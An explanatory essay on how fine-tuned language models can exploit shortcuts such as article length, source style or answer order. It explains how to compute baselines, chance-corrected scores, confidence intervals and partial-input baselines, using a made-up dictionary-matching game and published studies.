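# Testing whether a fine-tuned language model solves its task or relies on a hint

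## What is a shortcut, and why can a good test score hide it?

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. Many models are then fine-tuned, which means they are trained further on examples of one task, such as labelling news articles as real or fake. Each example pairs an input with the right answer. The training procedure compares the model's output with that answer, computes an error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it.

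A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the data at hand without doing the task the designers intended, so it fails when the data differ. Training only measures how well the model's outputs match the listed answers, so it favours any rule that produces them, including a shortcut.

The example throughout is a small dictionary game. A designer fine-tunes a model to name the word that a definition describes. The input contains a definition ("a piece of land planted with fruit trees"), a part-of-speech hint ("noun") and ten candidates: borrow, orchard, brittle, lantern, arrive, violin, humid, island, forgive, museum. The intended task is to match the definition to the right word, "orchard". A hint is a part of the input that narrows the possible answers without identifying the right one. Here it leaves five nouns, so a model that ignored the definition and picked a noun at random would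 be right one time in five, compared with one in ten if it picked from all the candidates.

The order of the candidates may also give away the answer. Suppose the designer, out of habit, always lists the right word before the other words of its kind, as in the list above. Then a player can get every item right by taking the first candidate that fits the hint, without reading the definition.

### Why a random split does not help

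On the designer's items, the rule of using the definition and the rule of picking the first fitting candidate give the same answers. They therefore have the same training error, and no computation on those items can distinguish them. Which rule the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. Verma (2026) makes this argument about fake-news detection in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* If all the real articles come from one publisher and all the fake ones from others, training a model to minimise its errors does not favour judging articles by their truth over judging them by their source's style.

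Researchers normally shuffle the examples, train on perhaps 80 per cent and test on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, because the test examples are new. But shuffling spreads the designer's habit evenly over both parts, so choosing the first fitting candidate works as well on the test set as it did in training.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer predicted the answer. At least three rules would have fitted the original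 pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. No number of additional test pictures of the same kind can show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on data drawn the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

A cue inserted in text has the same effect. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took short texts labelled with one of four emotional states and added the word "honestly" to none of the neutral texts, a third of the amusement texts, two thirds of the joy texts and all of the excitement texts. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018. Its accuracy of 0.914 on test texts with the same pattern would have suggested that it classified emotions well, but its accuracy fell to 0.203 on test texts with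 the pattern reversed.

### Fake news, sarcasm and the length of an article

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines six collections of text in which nobody planted the cues. They form three pairs, one of Urdu news, one of English news, and one of sarcastic or ironic posts. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages, on one collection of a pair. He then tested it on a randomly held-back fifth of that collection and, with no further training, on the other collection of the pair.

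| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on its own held-back fifth | Other collection | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 0.929 | Notri-Fact | 0.501 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 0.953 | Ax-to-Grind | 0.773 |
| WELFake (English news) | 0.988 | ISOT | 0.500 |
| ISOT (English news) | 1.000 | WELFake | 0.501 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 0.787 | TweetEval Irony (tweets) | 0.640 |

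Each task has two possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Three of the five models fell to that level. The sarcasm model did better than the table suggests, since a model fine-tuned on the tweets themselves reached only 0.685. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the opposite direction, from tweets to forum posts (several runs that all collapsed, and a run that a technical error prevented), so that result is best left out.

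Haroon attributes the collapse in accuracy on Urdu to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real items tend to be brief news dispatches and the fake ones longer opinion pieces. In Notri-Fact, both classes average 160 to 170 words, so a model that had learned to label long articles fake would label everything there fake. The fine-tuned model gave that label to 13,350 of 13,388 articles, although about half were real. When trained on Notri-Fact instead, where length was not a cue, the model kept an accuracy of 0.773 on Ax-to-Grind.

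(The paper reports the collapse as a macro F1 of 0.005. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. A model that answers "fake" almost every time still earns about 0.67 on the fake class, which puts the average near 0.34. The printed figure matches the F1 for the real class alone. The accuracy of 0.501 gives the plainer picture.)

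To control for length, Haroon also cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words before training and testing. F1 on the held-back fifth fell from 0.929 to 0.922, and Haroon concludes that length inflated the original score only marginally. But length still carries information after the cut, because the average real article has 35 words while long fake ones fill all 50. Haroon also did not test this new model on Notri-Fact, which would have shown whether the collapse went away. The two collections differ in subject too, with politics dominating one and cricket and entertainment prominent in the other. Length is a plausible cause of the collapse, and the near-constant answer does suggest some crude rule, but the experiment does not separate length from other possible causes.

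Length explains less for the English pair. WELFake's fake articles are longer than its real ones (893 words against 679), but the average article has more than a thousand tokens, or word pieces, and the model received only the first 256, so most of the difference was cut off. Source style is a more likely explanation, at least for ISOT, where every real article comes from the news agency Reuters.

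Verma's audit of ISOT supports this. After removing the agency's name and the duplicate articles, Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and got an F1 of 0.999 on a random split. F1 fell to 0.689 on topics absent from training, with the share of fake articles adjusted to match. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, the model ranked false statements above true ones hardly more often than chance, although those statements are also far shorter than ISOT's articles. A simple word-counting classifier still reached 0.926 after Verma deleted its thousand most predictive words, which suggests that the shortcut did not depend on any single giveaway.

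Developers choose between versions of a model by its score on validation data, which they set aside from the training pool. In the audit, the run that failed on new topics had a validation score of 0.9995, which developers would normally find reassuring.

### Three separate questions

Saying "the model uses a shortcut" can conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the data allow a shortcut, whether this particular model uses it, and whether the model could also do the task without it.

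A researcher can find a possible shortcut by examining the data alone, for instance by counting the words in real and fake articles, but needs an experiment on the fine-tuned model to learn whether it uses that shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did both kinds of test. They first looked for surface cues in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten cues passed their statistical checks. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measured how far the fine-tuned model's prediction shifted. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a successor trained on more text, relied on six. One cue that multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data had no confirmed effect on either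 model. The rewriting sometimes removed several cues together, so each measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue. Even so, the results show that two models fine-tuned on the same data can differ in which cues they use.

A model can also fail to use a cue because it has learned very little. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in which the right option was genuine text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, distinguished the two kinds of option slightly better than chance. Xin trained one model on the original questions and another on paraphrased ones without this cue, then tested both on questions in which one wrong option kept its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original questions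 did not measurably increase reliance on the cue. But after sixty training steps in a single run, the first model answered only 28 per cent of the original four-option questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a model trained for longer would not use the cue.

The question of whether the model could do without the shortcut is the easiest to forget. When accuracy collapses after someone reverses a cue, the collapse shows reliance on the cue. It does not show that the model has learned nothing else. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for how both can be present at once. Take a task with two labels, 1 and 0, and a cue with value *s*. Assume that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is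 known, and that the model has learned the training data's probabilities exactly. Then

log-odds of the model's prediction = log-odds from the content alone + λ(*s*),

where λ(*s*) = log [ P(*s* given label 1) / P(*s* given label 0) ].

The cue raises or lowers the odds of label 1 by a fixed factor, but the content still affects the prediction. Suppose a cue occurs in 80 per cent of the training examples with label 1 and 20 per cent of those with label 0. It is four times as common with label 1, so its presence multiplies the odds of label 1 by four. If the content alone gives label 1 a probability of 50 per cent, the cue raises it to 80 per cent. If the content alone gives 20 per cent, the cue raises it to 50 per cent.

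If this is roughly right, the content can be recovered without retraining. Matton and colleagues produce a version of each text for every value of the cue and average the model's predictions over the versions. For example, when the task is to infer someone's occupation from a biography, they use one version with male names and pronouns and one with female names and pronouns. On two text-classification benchmarks and six language models, the best variant of this method often came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the cue and the label were unrelated. Real models do not meet the assumptions exactly. Still, a model in the dictionary game that takes the first noun whenever that works could match definitions quite well once someone shuffles the candidates, or it could fail completely, and its original test score would be the same in both cases.

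### When using a hint is no fault

The designer of the dictionary game included the part-of-speech hint on purpose. Using it to narrow ten candidates to five nouns is part of the task if the claim is that the model picks the right word given a definition and a part of speech. But if the claim is that the model understands definitions, the score it could get from the hint alone isn't evidence for that. The game also tends to list the right word first, and correct answers based on that pattern don't support either claim.

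A cue is therefore not illegitimate just because it correlates with the answer. Ravuru and Srivastava found words in film reviews that strongly predicted the verdict, but they point out that these words do so because they express the verdict, which is what the task measures. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is a problem and found that very few rely on a formal causal definition. Most ask whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. A part-of-speech tag easily passes all four tests, yet a model that relied on it alone would not be using the definition.

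## What would a model score without doing the task?

A model that relied only on the part-of-speech hint would still get many items of the dictionary game right, and the designer can calculate how many before training anything. This baseline is the score a model would get from one particular way of avoiding the task.

Suppose the designer now shuffles the candidates, so that their order gives no hint of the answer, and replaces "museum" with the adverb "seldom". The ten candidates are then four nouns (orchard, lantern, violin, island), three verbs (borrow, arrive, forgive), two adjectives (brittle, humid) and one adverb. Each is the target, or right answer, equally often. The game and these numbers are made up.

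### Guessing with and without the hint

A player who picks one of the ten words at random scores 10 per cent, the chance baseline. Picking at random from only the words that fit the hint gives a higher score, by an amount that depends on the hint.

| Hint | Words that fit | Share of items | Chance of a right guess | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 4 | 40% | 25% | 10 points |
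| Verb | 3 | 30% | 33.3% | 10 points |
| Adjective | 2 | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Adverb | 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 points |

Every class contributes the same amount. A class of *n* words among *N* candidates comes up in *n*/*N* of the items, and a guess within it succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so the product is always 1/*N*. Adding up the classes gives

matched random choice = number of classes / number of candidates = 4/10 = 40%.

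The original list had five nouns, three verbs and two adjectives. With these three classes, matched random choice scores 30 per cent. Swapping one noun for an adverb raised this baseline by ten points, so a designer who changes the candidates to make the game harder or easier also has to recalculate the baseline.

If the number of options varies between items, the baseline is the average across items of one divided by the number of options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) uses this baseline for 3,842 exam questions. Twenty had three options and the rest had four, so chance was 25.04 per cent. Averaging barely changes the baseline from 25 per cent there, but it matters in the dictionary game, where the number of fitting words runs from one to four.

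### When some answers are right more often

The 40 per cent figure applies when all ten words are targets equally often. Suppose instead that the same ten words appear in every item, but "orchard" is the target in 28 per cent of items and each other word in 8 per cent. A player who knows these frequencies can use them when guessing.

| Rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick any of the ten at random | 10% |
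| Guess each word as often as it is the target | 13.6% |
| Always answer "orchard" | 28% |
| Pick at random among the words that fit the hint | 37% |
| Pick the most frequent target among the words that fit the hint | 52% |

The 13.6 per cent is the sum of the squared frequencies, because a guess is right when the player's word and the item's word independently match. *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts* (2025) uses this formula for its random baseline, alongside a majority-class baseline that always gives the most common label. Guessing by frequency can never beat the majority-class baseline, so reporting only the random baseline gives the model an easier score to beat.

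A player using only the hint and the target frequencies can score at most 52 per cent, the sum of the frequencies of the most common target under each hint (28 + 8 + 8 + 8). With equal frequencies, the sum is 40 per cent, the same as matched random choice. With unequal frequencies, matched random choice understates what a hint-only rule can score. A model with 55 per cent accuracy is 15 points above the baseline in the game with equal frequencies, but only three points above a rule that ignores the definitions in the game with unequal ones.

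A model can learn from its training examples which answers are most often correct. In Mantha's medical questions, short answers such as drug names recur often, and 64.5 per cent of the training questions share their answer with at least one other. A rule that ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in training scored 28.09 per cent. Mantha trained small scoring networks on top of unaltered language models, and the first versions reached about 33 per cent, eight points above chance but only five above that rule. The best version reached 46 per cent. When Mantha paired each question with the options of a different question, accuracy fell to chance. A model that only picked common answers would have stayed above chance in that test.

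Always giving the most frequent answer can be a much tougher baseline. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. The prompt lists the most frequent meaning first, and always picking the first scores 61.6 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the meanings, models still chose the same one on about 96 per cent of items, so they were not simply picking the first option. They might still favour common meanings, so 61.6 per cent remains the baseline even when the list is shuffled.

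### Returning several answers at once

Some tasks let a model return more than one answer, and accuracy no longer suffices to score it. Precision is the share of the returned answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model returned. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the dictionary game, each item has one right answer. A player who returns *k* words including the target has a precision of 1/*k* and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). If the target is missing, F1 is zero.

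The all-candidates baseline is the score of a player who returns everything. The name is not standard, and it has two readings that give very different numbers. Returning the full pool of ten earns a precision of 10 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Returning all the words that fit the hint earns an F1 of 0.40 on nouns, 0.50 on verbs, 0.67 on adjectives and 1 on the adverb. Weighting these by how often each hint appears gives

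0.4 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.54.

A player who gives a single answer has an F1 of 1 when right and 0 when wrong, so mean F1 equals accuracy. Matched random choice therefore scores 40 per cent, and a player who does not choose between the answers scores 14 points higher.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general result that a classifier that cannot tell the items apart maximises its expected F1 by labelling all of them positive. Applied to *m* words that fit the hint, one of them right, their formula gives an expected F1 of 2*k*/(*m*(*k* + 1)) for returning *k* words at random. For the four nouns, this rises from 0.25 with one word to 0.33, 0.375 and 0.40 with two, three and four, because the gain in recall from each extra word outweighs the loss in precision. Lipton and colleagues consider this behaviour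 undesirable in practice, since a system that applies rare labels to everything is of little use.

The result also depends on how the designer averages the scores. The 54 per cent is a mean over items. If the designer instead pools all the answers and calculates a single F1, the player has returned 30 words over ten items and found all ten targets. Precision is then one third, recall is 1 and F1 is 50 per cent. A baseline and a model's score are comparable only if the designer averages both the same way.

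Few studies report a row of this kind. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020), which assigns topic labels to tweets, includes one and calls it "all-labels-prediction". Giving every tweet every label resulted in a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.48. Giving every tweet the most common training label resulted in an F1 of 0.05, and giving it two common labels resulted in 0.29, because the mix of labels had changed between training and test. The study used the highest of these F1 scores, 0.48, as the baseline to beat. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), in a task of choosing plausible wrong options for exam questions, also includes a baseline that accepts every candidate.

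Other studies use a weaker baseline. *MoVa* (2025), on classifying moral values in text, derives the F1 of a classifier that guesses at random, answering "yes" as often as "yes" is correct. Its precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of positive examples, which the study gives as 0.1923. At that share, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have a higher F1 of 2 × 0.1923/1.1923, or about 0.32. A model with an F1 of 0.30 would therefore beat the random baseline but do worse than always answering "yes".

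The right baseline therefore depends on the scoring rule. If the dictionary game accepts exactly one word, the baseline is matched random choice, at 40 per cent. If the game scores lists of words by F1, the baseline is 54 per cent, and a model that names one word and is right 55 per cent of the time barely beats it. Recall alone would be useless as a score, because returning every word always earns 100 per cent.

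### Several baselines side by side

*Make Every Letter Count* (Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of metric matters on real data. The researchers prompted nine language models, without fine-tuning them, to say whether a Bavarian word was a translation of a similar-looking German word, an inflected form of a translation, or neither. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, and compared them with four simple rules.

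| Rule or model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random label | 0.250 |
| "Translation" if at most two letter edits separate the words, otherwise "neither" | 0.284 |
| Always "neither" | 0.300 |
| Logistic regression on spelling similarity | 0.364 |
| Mistral-7b, the weakest language model | 0.332 |
| Mistral-123b, the strongest language model | 0.567 |

Mistral-7b does worse than a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that only compares spellings and that the researchers trained on a small development set. Mistral-7b answered "neither" for more than 92 per cent of the pairs under each of the three labels, so it came close to always giving the most common label. Comparing the models only with a random label would have hidden this weakness, because all nine would have looked competent.

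Measured by accuracy, the best language model, Mistral-123b, does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the words and always answers "neither". That label is correct for 81,586 of the 99,700 test pairs, so the rule is right 81.8 per cent of the time. Mistral-123b's accuracy, calculated from its published error rates for each label, is about 80.7 per cent. Its macro F1 is nearly double the rule's, because the model finds many of the translations and the rule finds none. Litschko and colleagues chose macro F1 because the labels are very unequal in number and they wanted each to count the same.

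### Correcting a score for guessing

The chance-corrected score expresses a model's gain over a baseline as a share of the room above it:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For a model with 55 per cent accuracy in the even dictionary game, the choice of baseline changes the result by a factor of two:

- against chance: (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 50%
- against matched random choice: (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 25%

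The formula assumes that the player knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, succeeding with probability *b*. Accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. On this reading, the corrected score of 25 per cent means that the model knows a quarter of the answers from their definitions and picks a random fitting word for the others.

Examiners have long done the same thing by deducting marks for wrong answers. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation of medical exams, describes the usual rule, which gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for a wrong one, where *n* is the number of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of language models on microeconomics, uses this penalty under the name "normalized accuracy". With ten options, a model that gets 55 items right and 45 wrong scores 55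 − 45/9 = 50 points, the same 50 per cent as before.

The correction rests on the crude assumptions that examinees either know an answer completely or guess blindly, and that every wrong answer comes from guessing. Real examinees often have partial knowledge, and sometimes they know the answer but tick the wrong box. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of exam scoring, traces the earliest form of the correction to 1920 and notes that critics have attacked it ever since.

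A hint is a form of partial knowledge, so the criticism applies to the dictionary game. A player who follows the hint and never reads a definition scores 40 per cent. Correcting this score against chance gives 33 per cent, as if the player knew a third of the answers. Correcting it against matched random choice gives zero, as it should. But a definition can also give partial knowledge. A model might infer from "a piece of land planted with fruit trees" that the answer is a place, narrow the four nouns to "orchard" and "island", and then guess. If it could always narrow the four nouns to two, it would answer half of these items correctly, for a corrected score of one third, without ever narrowing the choice to one word. The corrected score is therefore best read as rescaled accuracy, not literally as the share of items "known".

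If a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, each format needs its own correction for chance. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether language models can identify the numerical precision they are running at, uses some questions with a chance level of one third and others with a chance level of one half. It corrects the accuracy on each format and averages the results. An accuracy of 60 per cent would become 40 per cent on the first format and 20 per cent on the second.

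*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, goes further and corrects each question for its own number of options before averaging. This can give a different result from correcting the total. Suppose the model with 55 per cent accuracy gets every adverb right and exactly half of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Against matched random choice, its corrected score is 33 per cent on nouns, 25 per cent on verbs and zero on adjectives, where guessing would also get half right. On the adverb, the formula divides zero by zero because the hint determines the answer and the baseline is already 100 per cent. Leaving the adverb out and averaging over the other nine words gives 23 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent from correcting the total. The breakdown by word class is more useful than either figure because it shows that the model improves most on random choice when the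 hint leaves the most options.

Researchers can also correct F1 scores, as long as the baseline is also an F1 score. For models that label distorted thinking in text, *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) assigns labels at random in proportion to their frequency and calculates the resulting F1. Weighting each label's F1 by the label's frequency again gives the sum of the squared frequencies. In the dictionary game, returning every fitting word gives the stronger F1 baseline, 54 per cent. Against that baseline, the model's corrected score is about 1 per cent.

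### How many items a comparison needs

A score on 200 items is an estimate, and another 200 items would give a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible items. For answers that are either right or wrong, with accuracy *p* on *n* items,

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 200 the standard error is 3.5 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 7 points, from 48 to 62 per cent. It lies wholly above 40 per cent, so the model very probably does better than matched random choice. It also contains the 54 per cent from returning every fitting word, so in F1 the same result does not separate the model from that baseline.

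The correction for guessing widens the interval because it divides by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. With matched random choice as the baseline, the corrected score of 25 per cent has an interval from about 14 to 37 per cent.

To test a model against a baseline, the designer must know the baseline rule's expected score on the actual items. For matched random choice, the designer can calculate this without simulation by averaging one divided by the number of fitting words across the items. The designer can also calculate how much a guesser's score might vary by luck. On 200 items with 80 nouns, 60 verbs, 40 adjectives and 20 adverbs, a player guessing among the fitting words would score above 46 per cent only about once in forty attempts. Detecting a smaller advantage requires more items. An observed score of 45 per cent is significantly above a baseline of 40 per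 cent only with about 380 items or more, and with 380 items a model whose true accuracy is 45 per cent would pass only about half the time.

These formulas rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero and the interval contains only 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that standard software includes. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval starts at 84 per cent. For the dictionary game's 200 items, the Wilson interval hardly differs from Miller's.

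Related items cause a larger error. If the designer writes five definitions for each target word, a model that knows "orchard" will probably get all five right, so the 200 items carry less information than 200 items with different target words would. Miller calculated standard errors for reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage, and on one of these tests, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

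Small tests often can't show whether a model does better than guessing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), two smaller models answered 21.94 and 31.01 per cent of the multiple-choice prompts correctly. The number of options varied, and neither score was significantly above guessing. The models may still have done better than guessing, but by too little for an exam of this size to detect.

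Sometimes the baseline is a measured score, such as that of a second model trained on the hint and candidates alone. Both scores then have sampling error. Part of this error comes from some items being easier than others for all models, so it is better to run both models on the same items and analyse the difference item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a programming test of 164 problems. Two models scoring around 50 per cent must differ by 11 points to be reliably distinguishable if one treats their results as separate samples, and by 8 points if one compares them problem by problem. Also averaging over many attempts at each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

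### Scoring items in pairs

Another way to reduce the credit for guessing is to group similar items with different answers and give a point only if the model gets the whole group right. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this with Winograd schemas, which test common sense using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large in the first sentence and too small in the second. The model must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, and the changed word reverses the answer. A model guessing at random would get a single sentence right 50 per cent of the time, but both sentences right only 25 per cent of the time.

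Elazar and colleagues scored RoBERTa both ways after fine-tuning it on Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences written by crowdworkers. They tested it on held-out Winogrande items and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a smaller set written by experts.

| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy on single sentences | Both twins right | Single score, corrected for chance | Paired score, corrected for chance |
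|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 136 | 89.71% | 79.41% | 79% | 73% |
| Winogrande | 284 | 71.49% | 58.45% | 43% | 45% |

The raw scores fall by 10 and 13 points, but some fall is inevitable when the requirement is stricter. The last two columns allow for this by correcting the published scores for guessing. On Winogrande the drop then disappears, because the paired score is about what we would expect from a model that solves 43 per cent of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. On the expert set a drop remains. The model failed 28 pairs and gave 28 wrong answers, so it got exactly one twin right in every failed pair. Since the twins have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference. Those 28 right answers counted in full towards the single-sentence score but not towards the paired score.

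Elazar and colleagues also tested six models without fine-tuning. They filled in the right noun and had each model choose between the two versions of the changed word, such as "large" and "small". On Winogrande, the models scored 53 to 59 per cent on single sentences and 8 to 21 per cent on pairs. Coin flips would score 25 per cent on pairs, so the models did worse than chance there, although Elazar and colleagues describe the results as random performance. The smaller version of BERT got exactly one twin right in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips. This suggests a fixed preference for one of the two words. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent on single sentences and zero on pairs, so the 25 per cent baseline applies only if the two guesses are independent.

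On the expert set, the two strongest of these models did much better, getting 48 and 58 per cent of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues give these scores little weight because the sentences contain cues. In a kind of partial-input baseline, they deleted both nouns from the text, and their fine-tuned RoBERTa still solved 40 per cent of the expert pairs.

The designer of the dictionary game could build pairs of items that share the same ten candidates, in the same order, and the hint "noun", but have different definitions, for example those of "orchard" and "violin". Independent guesses among the four nouns would get both items right one time in sixteen. Any fixed rule that ignores the definition, such as taking the first noun, would give the same answer twice and so never get both right. But pairing does not remove a cue that works on both items. If the designer went back to the old habit of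 moving the right word ahead of the other nouns, taking the first noun would solve every pair.

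## How much of a task can be solved from part of the input?

Matched random choice is the score of a single rule that the designer thought of. The candidates may also give away the answer in ways nobody has noticed. To look for these, researchers use a partial-input baseline, the score of a model that receives only part of the input. If such a model often picks the right word without seeing a definition, a high score with the definitions is weaker evidence that a model uses them.

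### Building the baseline

Suppose the designer enlarges the dictionary game to several thousand items, each with ten new candidates in random order, and keeps the same mix of word classes and hints. The designer draws the right words from a list of common words and the other candidates at random from the dictionary. Matched random choice still scores 40 per cent. But the right word now tends to be more familiar than the others that fit the hint, and a model could learn this.

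The designer can build a hint-only baseline in four steps:

1. Decide what to withhold. The claim is that the model uses definitions, so the definition goes and the hint and candidates stay.
2. Take a second copy of the original language model, from before the fine-tuning, and fine-tune it on the same training items with the definitions removed.
3. Give both models the same training budget: the same items, the same number of passes through them, and the same number of attempts at finding good settings.
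4. Test the second model on the same held-back items, also without definitions, and compare its score with chance, with matched random choice and with the main model's score.

An unequal tuning budget biases the comparison. If the designer spends weeks tuning the main model and trains the baseline once, the baseline will probably score too low, and the main model will look better than it is. Both models need enough training to learn something. A partial-input model trained for only sixty steps, as Xin's model was, would be weak evidence about the data.

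The results might look like this (the 31, 48 and 55 per cent are invented):

| Rule or model | Definitions in training | Definitions in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among fitting words | no training | no | 40% |
| Second model | no | no | 48% |
| Main model, definitions deleted | yes | no | 31% |
| Main model | yes | yes | 55% |

### A fixed rule, a second model, or the same model with a gap

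The first three rows all leave out the definition, but they measure different things.

Random choice among the fitting words is a fixed rule, so the designer can calculate its expected score exactly and knows which cue it uses. Such rules can score well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks that ask a model to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the attempt could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1 per cent of failures. When few failures have such a step, the labelled step is nearly always the one at which the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step is nearly always right. But fixed rules can only detect cues that somebody has already thought of.

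The second model searches for cues by itself. Its score of 48 per cent means that the candidates reveal more about the answer than the hint does, although the designer still has to find out how. The main model's chance-corrected score is 25 per cent against matched random choice but only 13 per cent against this baseline. The 48 per cent is a lower bound on how much of the task can be solved from the partial input, because a better model might find more cues.

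For the same reason, a partial-input score close to chance does not prove that the data are free of cues. A cue may also depend on both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by planting one code word in each sentence of a pair, so that only the two words together identify the label. A model that sees both sentences can then score 100 per cent without understanding them, while a model that sees one sentence can't do better than chance. In the dictionary game, a cue of this kind would exist if each definition started with the same letter as the right word.

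Testing the main model with the definitions deleted gives the least reliable baseline. It scored 31 per cent, below matched random choice, while the second model scored 48 per cent on the same input. The main model never saw an item without a definition in training, so its score mixes the loss of information with the effect of an unfamiliar format. Replacing the definition can be even more misleading than deleting it. If the designer swaps in the definition of another candidate, a model that follows definitions perfectly scores zero, even though a model could score 40 per cent from the hint alone.

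A high score from a model with part of its input missing is more informative, since the model can evidently find the answer without that part. It may still use that part when it has the full input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) says of partial-input baselines in general that success shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

### Judging an inference from one sentence

Partial-input baselines became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task that MNLI tests. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis is implied by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. For SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal little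 about the label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, the more varied successor to SNLI, it scored 53.9 per cent on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3 per cent on other kinds, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

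The cues came from the way crowd workers wrote. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a contradiction, they added "no" or "nobody", or described people as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For the neutral label, they often invented a reason or purpose, which made these hypotheses longer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words, counting punctuation marks as words, were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the example hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of hypotheses that followed from the premise.

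No single word explains the result, because even the most informative words were rare. A designer looking for one obvious clue would have found a few weak ones, while the classifier could combine hundreds.

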